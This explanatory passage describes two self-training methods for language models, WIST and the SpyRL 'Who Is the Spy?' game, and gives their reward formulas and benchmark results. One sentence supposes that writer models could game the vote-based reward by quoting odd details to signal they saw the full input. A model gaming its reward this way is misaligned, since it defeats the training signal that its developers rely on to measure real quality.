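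The benefit may be larger in fields where a model's own knowledge limits the questions it can write. When Li and colleagues applied WIST to medicine, average accuracy on three sets of medical exam questions rose by 1.8 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, 14.8 for the one with 8 billion and 10.0 for the one with 14 billion. WIST scored higher than both other methods at every size. In physics, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.7 to 10.0 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

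A web page can be wrong, though, and the proposer can misread a correct one. WIST removes malformed questions, as well as answers its matcher can't compare, but it has no outside check that an answer follows from the page. Li and colleagues say the method works best where correctness is easy to check, and that medicine and law remain difficult because several answers can be acceptable.

### A game with a known answer

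Documents don't help with a task that has no single right answer, such as writing a story. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, surround such a task with a second task whose answer the system knows because it chose the answer itself. Their game, SpyRL, resembles the party game "Who Is the Spy?" and has five players:

1. Four players, the civilians, receive the full input, such as a long report. The fifth, the spy, receives a copy with 20 percent of the text masked.
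2. All five do the same task, such as summarizing the report.
3. Each player reads the five results and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.

A vote for the real spy earns 1 and any other vote earns 0. The system assigned the spy's identity, so it can check every vote exactly. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If the spy gets m votes and the civilians get an average of c, the rewards are

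spy: −β(m − c)

civilian with v votes: β(m − c)/4 − λ(v − c)

where β and λ are constants. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two of the civilians get one each. Then c is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The two suspected civilians earn 0.125 each and the other two earn 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero. Civilians gain when the spy attracts votes and lose when they attract more than other civilians do, so each has a reason to write a better summary than the rest.

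Only the voters receive an exactly checked reward. The writers' reward comes from the voters' opinions, so the method depends on worse writers looking more like the spy. Wang and colleagues tested this in 100 games for each of two tasks, using GPT-4o to rank the texts, and found that players with more votes had written worse texts on average. This correlation could weaken if the writers learned to signal that they had seen the full input, for instance by quoting odd details from it.

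In a blind comparison, ten doctoral students ranked stories and other texts written for 400 prompts. They preferred the texts from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with SpyRL to the untrained model's for 80 percent of prompts from one collection and 85 percent from another. They also preferred them to texts from the same model trained with Absolute Zero, for 74 and 72 percent of prompts, which is less surprising because Absolute Zero trains on code. When GPT-4o judged summaries, those from an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SpyRL beat the untrained version's 75 percent of the time.

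Models trained on rubric scores from a stronger judge are a harder comparison for SpyRL. It won 59 and 56 percent of comparisons against training with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 49 and 48 percent against training with GPT-4o as the judge. SpyRL therefore roughly matched training on GPT-4o's rubric scores, without the $900 cost of those judgements. However, GPT-4o also decided these comparisons, and it may have favoured the model trained on its own scores.

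Wang and colleagues also adapted the game to mathematics. Each player writes and solves a problem based on a source text, but the spy sees the text with 40 percent of it masked. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.5 to 93.4 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for R-Zero and 89.3 percent for Absolute Zero.

Skills learned on one task did not always transfer to others. A model trained on the writing game also wrote slightly better summaries, and a model trained on summaries wrote better stories. But when GPT-4o compared a model trained on the mathematics game with the untrained version, it chose the trained model's stories only 41 percent of the time and its summaries only 42 to 46 percent of the time.
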